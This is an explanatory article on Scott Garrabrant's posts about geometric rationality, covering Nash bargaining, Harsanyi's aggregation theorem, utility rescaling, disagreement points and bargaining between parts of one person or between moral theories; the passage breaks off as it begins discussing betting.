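# Scott Garrabrant on Nash bargaining and the geometric aggregation of preferences

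## The problem of combining preferences, and the tools for it

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning several people's preferences into a single choice. The best-known method assigns a number, called a utility, to how well each option serves each person, and picks the option with the largest sum. A method from bargaining theory uses each person's gain over having no agreement, and picks the option with the largest product of gains. In a series of posts in late 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued that multiplying is the better default between distinct parties, whether these are different people or conflicting parts of one person, and that adding is appropriate within a single party. His argument relies on results from the 1940s and 1950s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, John Nash, and John Harsanyi.

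### The posts and their reception

Garrabrant worked on the Agent Foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. His earlier work includes finite factored sets, a mathematical treatment of causation and time, which he explained in the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

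Garrabrant had wanted to write the series for months and planned to spend December 2022 on it, but in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good. Garrabrant decided that effective altruists needed the ideas at once and wrote nearly everything in about a week. He posted seven of the eight pieces by 27 November and the last on 21 December. Some of his aims were practical. He wanted people in the movement to stop feeling guilty whenever they took time off for fun, and to resist arguments in which a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit outweighs everything else.

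The posts appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose users vote on the best posts of a past year. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of that year's 5,330 posts reached the final vote. Garrabrant's second post, on betting, came 17th, and his opening post came 121st. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought there was a decent chance that the series was the most important contribution of 2022, though he wasn't confident, and he regretted that people had built so little on it. A few writers have since extended the mathematics, but *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a re-explanation from December 2025, opens by saying that the original was hard to follow and that Garrabrant had not written much about it recently.

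### Lotteries and utility functions

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions, that person acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single numerical function. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a standard version of these conditions, called the VNM axioms. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if they find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C. Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

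The fourth axiom, independence, matters most for what follows. Garrabrant states it in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022). Write A ⪯ B for "B is at least as good as A". Then for any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p short of certainty,

A ⪯ B if and only if pC + (1 − p)A ⪯ pC + (1 − p)B.

With probability p the person gets C either way, so C should have no bearing on the choice.

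Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit to explain where the utilities come from. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and assign these utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Suppose s is 0.6 and an apple's utility, found the same way, is 0.2. Independence lets us replace each fruit in a coin flip between the strawberry and the apple with its equivalent gamble. The overall chance of a banana, and so the utility of the coin flip, is then half of 0.6 plus half of 0.2, or 0.4. The utility of a lottery is therefore the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

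However, the choice of 1 for the banana and 0 for the coconut was arbitrary. Other endpoints give different numbers for the same preferences. As Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem*, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. The constant b moves the zero and a changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

This is harmless when only one person is involved, but it makes combining two people's preferences awkward. Ann and Bob want to spend an evening together, and both assign staying at home a value of 0.

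| Option | Ann | Bob | Sum | Bob, in units a tenth the size | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 15 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 25 |
| Dinner | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| Hike | 3 | 6 | 9 | 60 | 63 |

In the first set of units the concert has the largest sum; in the second, the hike does. Yet Bob has not changed his mind about anything. He ranks the evenings as before and would accept exactly the same gambles. (His zero makes no difference here, since adding a constant to all his numbers raises every sum by the same amount.)

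Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, concludes that comparisons of utility between people make no sense, because only the preferences are real and many utility functions represent each person's preferences equally well. A commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, objected that utilitarians usually want to add up welfare, not the satisfaction of goals. Garrabrant agreed that he should have said he meant preference utilitarianism. This limits his claim, because someone who believes in a common scale of well-being has an answer to the problem of units, though they would still have to say how to measure well-being.

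### Harsanyi's case for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the strongest formal argument for a sum. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, and that the group respects unanimity. This means that if everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it better, the group ranks it higher. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

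For two people the derivation takes only a few steps, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set out. Put each person's worst outcome at 0, and the group's utility when both get their worst at 0 as well. Ann might get something worth a to her and Bob something worth s to him. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives both of them their prize and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives Ann her prize and Bob his worst, and tails does the reverse. Ann has an even chance of her prize in both gambles, and so does Bob, so by unanimity the group must be indifferent. Since the group also maximizes expected utility,

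½U(a, s) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, s).

The group's utility for both prizes is therefore the sum of its utilities for each prize alone. When Bob's outcome is fixed, the group has Ann's preferences by unanimity, so U(a, 0) = wa for some constant w. Likewise, U(0, s) = vs for some constant v, so U(a, s) = wa + vs.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but its premises give no way to find them. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, we can divide his weight by ten and keep the group's choice the same, but we still need to know his original weight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi thought moral agents must act as if they could compare utilities between people, even if such comparisons have no factual basis. Anyone who would multiply utilities rather than add them has to reject one of the theorem's premises, and Garrabrant rejects the premise that a group must obey independence.

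Garrabrant shares Harsanyi's starting point. In a separate theorem, from 1953, Harsanyi equated moral judgment with the preferences of an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. This is a form of the veil of ignorance, in which someone chooses for a group as if they did not know which member they are. Garrabrant allows the chances to be unequal and reads a person's weight as the probability of being that person. In a weighted sum of utilities, only the product of this weight and the scale of the person's utility matters, so it is easy to confuse the question of how much weight to give a person with the question of how to scale their utility.

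### Nash's solution

Nash considered two people who could gain by cooperating, and asked how much each should expect from the bargain. He set each person's utility at zero for the outcome in which they do not cooperate. Bargaining theory calls this outcome the disagreement point, and Garrabrant calls it the zero point. Nash also let the two agree to gambles, so any probability mix of available bargains is also available.

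He then laid down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, gives them in modern form. The answer must be Pareto optimal, so that no other option is better for one person and no worse for the other. It must be symmetric: if swapping the two people leaves the bargaining problem as it was, they get equal gains. It must not depend on the units or zeros in which we happen to write the utilities. Last comes independence of irrelevant alternatives: if we remove options that the two would not have chosen anyway, the choice stays the same. Narahari adds that neither person may end up worse off than at the disagreement point. Only one rule meets all the conditions, namely to maximize

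(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point.

For Ann and Bob, the products are 15 for the concert, 40 for dinner and 18 for the hike, so they have dinner. Writing Bob's utilities in units a tenth the size would multiply all three products by ten without changing the choice. But the choice does depend on the zero point. If Bob's alternative to an agreement were ten units worse than an evening at home, his gains would be 11, 14 and 16, the products would be 165, 140 and 48, and the concert would win. Multiplying therefore requires a zero point for each person instead of the common unit that adding requires.

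To prove his result, Nash takes the available bargain with the largest product of gains and chooses units in which each person gains 1 from it. No available bargain can then have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into the original bargain would give a product above 1, the maximum. All the available bargains therefore lie on or below the line where the gains sum to 2, and a symmetric square with one side on that line encloses them. If everything in the square were available, Pareto optimality and symmetry would make (1, 1) the answer. Going back from the square to the real set removes only options that were not chosen, so the answer is still (1, 1). In these units the bargain with the largest product also has the largest sum, a fact Garrabrant uses in his own argument.

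Nash also worked through an example in which Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so someone maximizing the sum would leave it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which raises the sum from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56. Jack gets the ball in Nash's solution because he gains less from the trade, so one more unit is a larger proportional improvement for him than two more would be for Bill.

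If we drop symmetry, some people can have more influence than others. For any number of people, the weighted solution maximizes the product of (uᵢ − dᵢ)^wᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the VNM independence axiom are different conditions, despite their similar names. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, Ann and Bob should still choose dinner if the hike becomes impossible. Under VNM independence, mixing the same third lottery into two options in the same proportion should not change which one is preferred. Nash assumed a version of the VNM axiom for each individual's preferences and independence of irrelevant alternatives for the bargain. Garrabrant can therefore deny VNM independence for the group and keep everything in Nash's proof.

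### The geometric expectation

Garrabrant's third post, *The Geometric Expectation* (2022), gives the weighted product a name and a general definition. Let f assign a non-negative number to each possibility x, which has probability P(x). The ordinary expectation, E f, multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies:

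G f = exp(E ln f) = ∏ f(x)^P(x).

If f is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the ordinary expectation is 5 and the geometric expectation is √2 × √8 = 4. The two forms in the definition agree because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms: ln ∏ f(x)^P(x) = Σ P(x) ln f(x), which is E ln f. Since the exponential function is increasing, maximizing G f is the same as maximizing E ln f. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) gives that name to a family of techniques that do this, including Kelly betting, in which a gambler sizes each bet to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

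In the Nash solution, the "possibilities" are the people one might turn out to be. If Ann and Bob are equally likely, dinner scores √(10 × 4), about 6.3, and the concert scores √(15 × 1), about 3.9. If one expects to be Ann with probability 0.8, the concert scores higher, at about 8.7 compared with 8.3 for dinner.

A commenter on the third post worried that most things worth maximizing can be negative, and the geometric expectation doesn't work with negative values. Another replied that a bounded utility function can always be shifted until it is positive. A third commenter pointed out that the winning option depends on how far the function is shifted. In bargaining, the zero point determines the shift, provided that the parties can agree on that point.

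Garrabrant first takes the ordinary expectation of each person's utility over uncertainty about the world, as von Neumann and Morgenstern would, and then takes the geometric expectation over who one might be. Suppose Ann and Bob toss a fair coin to choose between the concert and the hike. Ann's expected utility is (15 + 3)/2 = 9 and Bob's is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5, so the coin toss scores √(9 × 3.5), about 5.6. This is higher than the concert's 3.9 and the hike's 4.2, which violates the independence axiom, though dinner still scores higher. Taking the geometric expectation over the coin as well would give the fourth root of 15 × 1 × 3 × 6, about 4.1, which lies between the scores for the concert and the hike.

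## Why multiply: the option that adding and equalizing both choose

Garrabrant begins his case for multiplying utilities with two moral views. A utilitarian wants the largest total utility, and an egalitarian wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible. In the opening post of the series, he puts both behind the veil of ignorance and asks what they would need to know before choosing.

The utilitarian maximizes expected utility over who they might turn out to be. This requires a weight and a utility scaling factor for each person, but no zero points. The egalitarian can ignore the weights, because they put the worst-off person first no matter how unlikely they are to be that person. But they need both a zero point and a scaling factor for everyone to tell who is worst off.

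Either view can go badly wrong if the utilities are wrong, as Garrabrant illustrates with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets a bazillion units of utility from every cookie, so a utilitarian should spend nearly everything on cookies for him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and the best possible world gives him a bazillionth of a unit. He is always the worst off, so an egalitarian should spend nearly everything on raising him from zero to a bazillionth. Philosophers call such beings utility monsters, and we can turn anyone into one by choosing the units and zero point of their utility.

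Garrabrant thinks we have some hope of finding the weights and the zero points. He thinks the weights are close to an empirical question about the prior probability of finding oneself to be a given person, and that the zero points should describe some achievable default world. He has no direct answer for the scaling factors, which both views need.

Garrabrant resolves this by choosing scaling factors that lead the utilitarian and the egalitarian to the same option. Given fixed weights and zero points, such factors exist if lotteries are allowed and at least one option leaves everyone above zero. The option both choose is the Nash bargaining solution.

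### An example with three options

Suppose Ann and Bob have equal weights and zero points at 0, and must choose X, Y, Z or a lottery over them.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Sum | Ann, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Z | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the original units, the utilitarian picks X. The egalitarian rejects Z, which leaves Bob with only 0.6, in favor of a lottery with a 16% chance of Z and an 84% chance of Y. This lottery gives Ann and Bob about 0.94 each, and no lottery gives the worse-off person more. Someone who multiplies picks Z, whose product of 3.6 is the highest of any option or lottery.

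If we now divide Ann's utilities by 6 and Bob's by 0.6, each of them gets 1 from Z. Z then has the largest sum and gives the worse-off person the most, so all three rules pick it. This rescaling multiplies Bob's utilities by ten relative to Ann's. The utilitarian rule would pick Z with any multiplier between about 6.7 and 15, but the egalitarian rule picks it only at exactly ten.

### The proof

Start with any scaling factors and find the option, A, that maximizes

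w₁ ln u₁ + … + wₙ ln uₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's expected utility above their zero point and the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. This is the logarithm of the weighted Nash product. Everyone gets more than zero from A, because the logarithm falls without limit as a utility approaches zero. No option with different utilities can tie with A, since the logarithm curves downward and a mixture of the two would then beat both.

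Multiplying person i's utility by a constant c adds wᵢ ln c to the expression for every option, so A still has the highest value. We can therefore choose units in which everyone gets a utility of 1 from A, as Nash did in his proof.

Suppose the utilitarian could now find an option B with a weighted sum of 1 + ε, where ε > 0. A lottery that gives B with a small probability p and A otherwise has a weighted sum of 1 + pε, which grows at the rate ε as p increases from zero. The weighted sum of logarithms starts growing at the same rate, because the slope of ln u is 1/u and everyone's u is 1 at A. A small chance of B would then give a higher weighted sum of logarithms than A does, which contradicts the choice of A. So no option has a weighted sum above 1, and the utilitarian can do no better than A.

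If an option gave someone more than 1 and nobody less than 1, its weighted sum would be above 1, which we have just shown to be impossible. So the only option that gives everyone at least 1 is the one that gives everyone exactly 1, and the egalitarian chooses it.

### Is it the only such option?

Caspar Oesterheld commented on the post that this proves the Nash solution has the property but doesn't show whether other options have it. Garrabrant had written that the solution was almost unique. He replied that this might have been wrong, edited the post, and gave a counterexample with three people.

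Three people have utilities a, b and c, with equal weights. The only limits are that a is at most 1 and that b² + c² is at most 1, so only the second and third people compete with each other. Nash's solution gives the first person 1 and the other two about 0.71 each. But suppose we multiply the three utilities by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. At the point where a is 1, b is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the rescaled utilities are 0.1, 0.36 and 0.64, and no other point has a larger sum. The first person is the worst off and cannot get any more, so an egalitarian who looks only at the minimum would also accept this point. Other multipliers give the same result for any other split between the second and third people that gives both of them something.

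The option is unique again if the egalitarian also requires everyone to have the same utility. We can choose units so that this common utility is 1. Since the utilitarian accepts this option, no option has a weighted average utility above 1. The average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so no option has a weighted average of log utilities above zero. This option reaches zero, so it must be the Nash solution.

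Garrabrant had also described an intermediate rule, in which the egalitarian first raises the minimum as far as possible and then does the same for those who can still gain. This rule avoids this counterexample because it would equalize the rescaled 0.36 and 0.64, but he was unsure whether it guarantees uniqueness in general.

### Earlier versions, and what the scaling factors mean

Economists had known the main result for decades. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) credits Harsanyi with first establishing, in 1959, that the right rescaling exists. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley then made it into a principle. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), he wrote that an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling factors make it "both equitable and efficient", where "efficient" means that it maximizes the total.

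Matveenko reports in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* that Yaari named Shapley's two criteria "egalitarian" and "utilitarian" in 1981. Matveenko also proves a version for any number of people with unequal bargaining powers. In that version, the coefficient on a person's utility in the utilitarian's sum is the egalitarian's scaling factor times that person's bargaining power. This is Garrabrant's theorem in different terms. Garrabrant also interprets a person's bargaining power as the probability of being that person.

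The rescaling depends on which options are available, so it doesn't reveal how Ann's utility really compares with Bob's. In the published version of *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), Shapley treated the comparison as a derivative concept, implicit in the solution. If we add a fourth option, W, worth 10 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, its product is 5, so it replaces Z as the Nash solution. To make W worth 1 to each of them, we must now multiply Bob's utilities by 20 relative to Ann's, instead of by 10, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

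Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, raised a related doubt about Shapley's more general method. They showed that it can treat people with identical preferences and endowments very differently, which makes it hard to interpret its weights as utility comparisons. Nash's symmetry condition rules out this unequal treatment in simple bargaining, but the W example shows that the scaling factors still depend on the menu.

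The same example shows the appeal of the main rival to Nash's solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain from any agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With X, Y and Z, Ann's maximum is 10 and Bob's is 1, so the rule picks Z, which gives each of them 60%. When W is added, the rule picks a lottery with a two-thirds chance of W and a one-third chance of Y, which gives each of them about 67%. Nash's solution gives Ann her maximum and cuts Bob from 0.6 to 0.5, even though the only change was an added option.

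On the other hand, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on options that nobody chooses. If we remove Y from the options X, Y and Z, Bob's maximum falls to 0.6, and the rule moves from Z to a lottery over X and Z worth about 7.1 to Ann and 0.43 to Bob. Nash's solution stays at Z because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Changing the units of utility doesn't change either rule's answer, so the difficulty of comparing utilities between people is a reason to look beyond a plain sum, but it doesn't by itself lead to a product.

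### Closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian?

If two people's utilities did share a common scale, the Nash solution would always lie somewhere between the egalitarian's choice and the utilitarian's. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argued that it leans toward the utilitarian. Whenever it agrees with the egalitarian, it also agrees with the utilitarian, but it can agree with the utilitarian alone. For example, suppose one option gives two people 0 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 0.7. The second option has both the largest sum and the largest product, while an egalitarian would mix the two options to give each person about 0.77.

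Rachmilevitch also considered problems in which each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, and defined a midpoint as the option that maximizes the average of the total utility and the minimum utility. In these problems, the Nash solution falls between this midpoint and the utilitarian's choice.

In a 2023 follow-up, Rachmilevitch used a different midpoint and got a mixed result. Two people divide a pie, and their utilities are their shares raised to the powers α and β, which are unequal and both between 0 and 1. The Nash division is closer to the utilitarian one if α + β is less than 1, and closer to the egalitarian one if it is more than 1. So which one it is closer to depends on how we measure closeness and on how quickly the benefit of extra pie shrinks as a person's share grows.

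With three people, the Nash solution may not even be a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. Suppose three people divide a pie that is worth 3 to the first person, 2 to the second and 0.3 to the third, and the value of a share is proportional to its size. The utilitarian solution gives the whole pie to the first person, and the egalitarian solution gives everyone a share worth 0.24 to them. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie. That third is worth 0.67 to the second person, which is more than they get from either of the other solutions.

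Some readers of Garrabrant's post doubted that the positions he called utilitarian and egalitarian deserved those names. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that satisfying someone's preferences can differ from improving their welfare. If someone kicks a puppy without my knowledge, that thwarts my goals but arguably leaves my welfare unchanged. He also doubted that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips in a world where 99.99% of agents wanted only paperclips. Multiplying doesn't avoid this problem, because the weights of agents with identical preferences add up in the exponent. Oesterheld replied that usage differs by field. Social choice theorists usually apply these terms to the satisfaction of preferences, since they have a solid account of where the utility numbers come from, and philosophers more often apply them to pleasure or well-being.

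Another commenter, SMK, thought maximizing the minimum was a nonstandard definition of egalitarianism. It is closer to John Rawls's theory of justice, and whether that theory is egalitarian is disputed. Rawls also did not apply the rule to utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic justice*, economists took some time to realize that his principle concerns primary goods, which are things such as rights and income that people need whatever their aims. These objections do not affect the mathematics, but they weaken the suggestion that the theorem reconciles two major moral traditions, because many members of both would not accept that these two rules represent their views.

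### Where do the zero points come from?

The theorem takes the zero points as given, and the outcome depends heavily on them. Suppose two people can split $100 if they agree, get nothing if they don't, and value each dollar equally. With equal weights, they get $50 each. If one of them has an outside offer of $40 and takes x dollars from the split, the product of the gains is (x − 40)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 70. Each extra dollar of fallback raises that person's share by 50 cents, so someone with a fallback of $90 would get $95.

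Making the other side's fallback worse has the same effect. If one person can credibly threaten to cost the other $40 if the talks fail, the product becomes x(140 − x), and the person making the threat again gets $70. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor describes a version of bargaining in which each side names a fallback strategy, and the disagreement point is the outcome of playing those strategies against each other. This gives each side a reason to prepare a strategy that hurts the other. Diffractor proposes some disagreement points that depend less on threats but leaves the problem open.

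Garrabrant wants the zero to be a default world that we could actually bring about, and he suggests that understanding boundaries might help define it. A boundary separates what is one party's own business from what is another's. Suppose, for example, that polluting a river is worth $60 to a factory and costs a neighbor $100. If the default is that the factory may pollute, the neighbor pays it to stop, and the Nash price is $80, which leaves each of them $20 better off. If the default is a clean river, the factory cannot offer the neighbor enough to accept pollution, so no money changes hands. The river ends up clean in both cases, but the neighbor is $80 richer when a clean river is the default.

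Drawing the boundary therefore means deciding who has a right to what, which is much of what people dispute when they argue about fairness. Garrabrant did not claim to have solved this. At the end of the series, he admitted that he didn't have the math for a complete framework, and he named the origin of the zero points as one of the flaws he had not drawn attention to.

### What the weights decide

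Even with the zero points settled, the weights can still take us almost anywhere. Let p be a Pareto optimal point at which everyone has positive utility. When lotteries are available, the set of possible utilities has no dents, so we can draw a line (or, with more people, a plane) that touches it at p and has every other possibility on or below it. In symbols, there are coefficients φᵢ such that φ₁u₁ + … + φₙuₙ is never larger than its value at p, which we can call S. Now choose the weights

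wᵢ = φᵢpᵢ / S.

The weights add up to 1, and with them p maximizes the weighted product. For any other option u, the weighted average of the ratios uᵢ/pᵢ is (φ₁u₁ + … + φₙuₙ)/S, which is at most 1. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding ordinary mean, so the weighted product of the ratios is also at most 1, and u's weighted product is no higher than p's.

In the example with X, Y and Z, any weight for Ann between 0.4 and 0.6 selects Z. A weight of 0.8 would instead justify an even chance of X and Z, which is worth 8 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob.

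So if we may choose the weights afterwards, we can get any efficient agreement that benefits everyone by multiplying. We can also get it by adding, since the coefficients φᵢ make p the maximum of a weighted sum. But the product ties the weights more closely to what people get. When two people with fallbacks of zero split $100, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give them $70 and $30, whereas a weighted sum would give everything to the person with the larger weight. Equal weights also produced a split of $70 and $30 in the example with the $40 fallback, so someone who saw only the agreement could not tell whether one person counted for more or had a better alternative.

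### Side payments

The Nash solution also depends on which options are available. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. But Bob would gladly buy Alice's tokens for far more than 50 cents. If they can also pay each other, the Nash solution is for Bob to take all the tokens, exchange them for $1 billion and pay Alice half.

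The Nash solution to the first problem was Pareto optimal only among the listed options. When both people value money at a constant rate and can afford the necessary payments, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree. Both maximize the total surplus in dollars and then divide it equally. Money is the common unit that the utilitarian lacked, so the two people's gains can again be added to choose the option.

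A commenter objected to giving Alice half. The commenter argued that a fair split would also give her $500 million if she too could exchange tokens for $10 million each, so the proposal places no value on Bob's ability to get a better rate. The post's author replied that neither of them gets anything without the other's agreement, and that Bob's rate was a matter of luck. If Bob had paid for it, the author added, he should recover his costs before they divide the rest.

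This reply assumes a zero point where both leave with nothing. If each already owned 50 tokens, Alice's fallback would be 50 cents and Bob's $500 million, and the same rule would give Alice about $250 million and Bob about $750 million.

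## Bargaining between the parts of one person

Garrabrant also applies Nash bargaining inside a single person, by treating conflicting desires as parties with their own utilities and weights. In his post *Respecting your Local Preferences*, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. If the larger part won outright, the person would never play. Under Nash bargaining, they spend two thirds of their time on saving the world and one third on games. The world-saving part then proposes a different arrangement. Because some people have much more power to save the world than others, the person would work only if they turn out to have a lot of it, and play games otherwise.

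### Five kinds of world

To test this idea, suppose that there are five equally likely kinds of world, and that an hour of effort in world 5 does five times as much good as an hour in world 1, with the others in between. Let pᵢ be the share of time that the person would spend on saving the world in world i. The saving achieved is then

S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅,

and the total play time is 5 − (p₁ + … + p₅). Garrabrant puts an astronomically large number in front of S to represent how much is at stake, but this only changes the unit and has no effect on the bargain.

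The result depends on who the parties are and what they bargain over.

| Bargain | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | Saving achieved | Total play time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each world settled separately | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 |
| One pooled gaming part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| A gaming part in each world | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |

The world-saving part then proposes a pooled bargain, which treats the desire to play as one party that cares only about total play time, and maximizes S^(2/3) × (play time)^(1/3). Both parties do better than they would by bargaining over each world separately, because the person stops working in worlds 1 and 2, where work does little good, and stops playing in the others.

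Garrabrant thinks this is a mistake, because the part of him that wants to play wants to play in this world and doesn't much care what happens in the others. He believes that if he could ask it before he knew which world he was in, it would choose less play spread equally over the worlds rather than more play concentrated in a few. He calls the pooled bargain exploitation, because the gaming parts in worlds 3, 4 and 5 get no play in their own worlds and are compensated with play in worlds they don't care about.

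He therefore splits the gaming part into five, each with a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − pᵢ. The person now maximizes the fifteenth root of

S¹⁰(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

The AM-GM inequality gives the answer without calculus. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. Multiplying the last five factors by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 doesn't change the best choice, and it leaves fifteen numbers, ten copies of S and the five numbers 10i(1 − pᵢ). The five add up to 150 − 10S, so all fifteen add up to 150 whatever the person does, and their arithmetic mean is always 10. Their geometric mean is therefore largest if all fifteen are 10. This requires i(1 − pᵢ) = 1, or pᵢ = (i − 1)/i, which makes S = 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, as required.

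Every gaming part now gets at least a fifth of its time. When the person settles each world separately, every gaming part gets a third. Compared with that, the parts in worlds 1 and 2 gain, the part in world 3 stays at a third, the part in world 4 falls to a quarter, and the part in world 5 falls to a fifth. Garrabrant attributes the loss in world 5 to the world-saving parts in the other worlds, which also care about what the person does in world 5. He acknowledges that one could argue for even more play, since those other parts are not around to enforce the deal.

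The case for abandoning the separate settlement is weaker than it looks. If every gaming part must keep at least its third, no pᵢ can be above 2/3, and S cannot be above 10. So once the gaming parts are separate, the separate settlement is already Pareto optimal, and any change makes some part worse off. The person moves away from it by choosing to bargain over all five worlds at once, starting from zero. The example also depends on Garrabrant's report of what his gaming part wants. Someone whose gaming part cared about total play across possible worlds would have no reason to reject the pooled bargain.

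### One bargain or many

The question of what to bargain over also arises for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the theories as parties to a bargain, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies with weights a and b doesn't change the result, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). Splitting the gaming part changed the result only because the five new parts had different preferences.

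In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and commonsense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors using the money to reduce extinction risk. Commonsense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors helping the homeless.

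| Option | Utilitarian theory | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny flips a fair coin for each, and each theory gets 0 on average. If they bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the decision that matters less to it, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, and each theory gets 9.

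Combining the decisions helps both of Jenny's theories because each cares about both decisions. The local gaming parts have nothing to trade, since each cares about only one world. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't conclude that we should combine decisions, because nobody can bargain over every decision they will ever face at once, and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. They count it against the Nash approach that its answer depends on the grouping. Adding the theories' values, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory, avoids this problem as long as the theories treat the issues as separate.

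The five-worlds example has the same weakness. If only worlds 4 and 5 were possible, Garrabrant's method would give games 37.5% of the time in world 4 and 30% in world 5, instead of 25% and 20%. So how much a person plays in world 5 depends on which other worlds they once thought possible. A commenter on the post, citing Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, similarly said that bargaining across situations may depend too much on prior probabilities.

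Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the Nash approach is worse than at least one version of adding. Their other main complaint concerns a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in this position want to split the money. If value is proportional to spending, the Nash approach recommends a split, but it ranks a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole amount equally high. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin toss.

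They also examine whether bargaining stops an unlikely theory with enormous stakes from taking over, as Garrabrant hoped it would, and find that it helps but offers no guarantee. Suppose Heiyau gives a 1% chance to the view that insects can suffer, and the fallback is no better for insects than her usual projects. The number of insects then makes no difference, because it only changes the unit in which the insect view's gains are measured. But the insect view still gets everything it wants if the other view, by conceding, gives up less than about 1% of what it would still gain over the fallback. This condition is easy to meet when the fallback is bad enough for the other view.

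### Betting as a bargain between possible selves

In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, the second post of the series, Garrabrant also treats a person's possible selves as parties to a bargain. The narrator has $100 and can bet any amount of it at even odds on a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. Betting all of it on heads would maximize his expected wealth, leaving him with $200 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.

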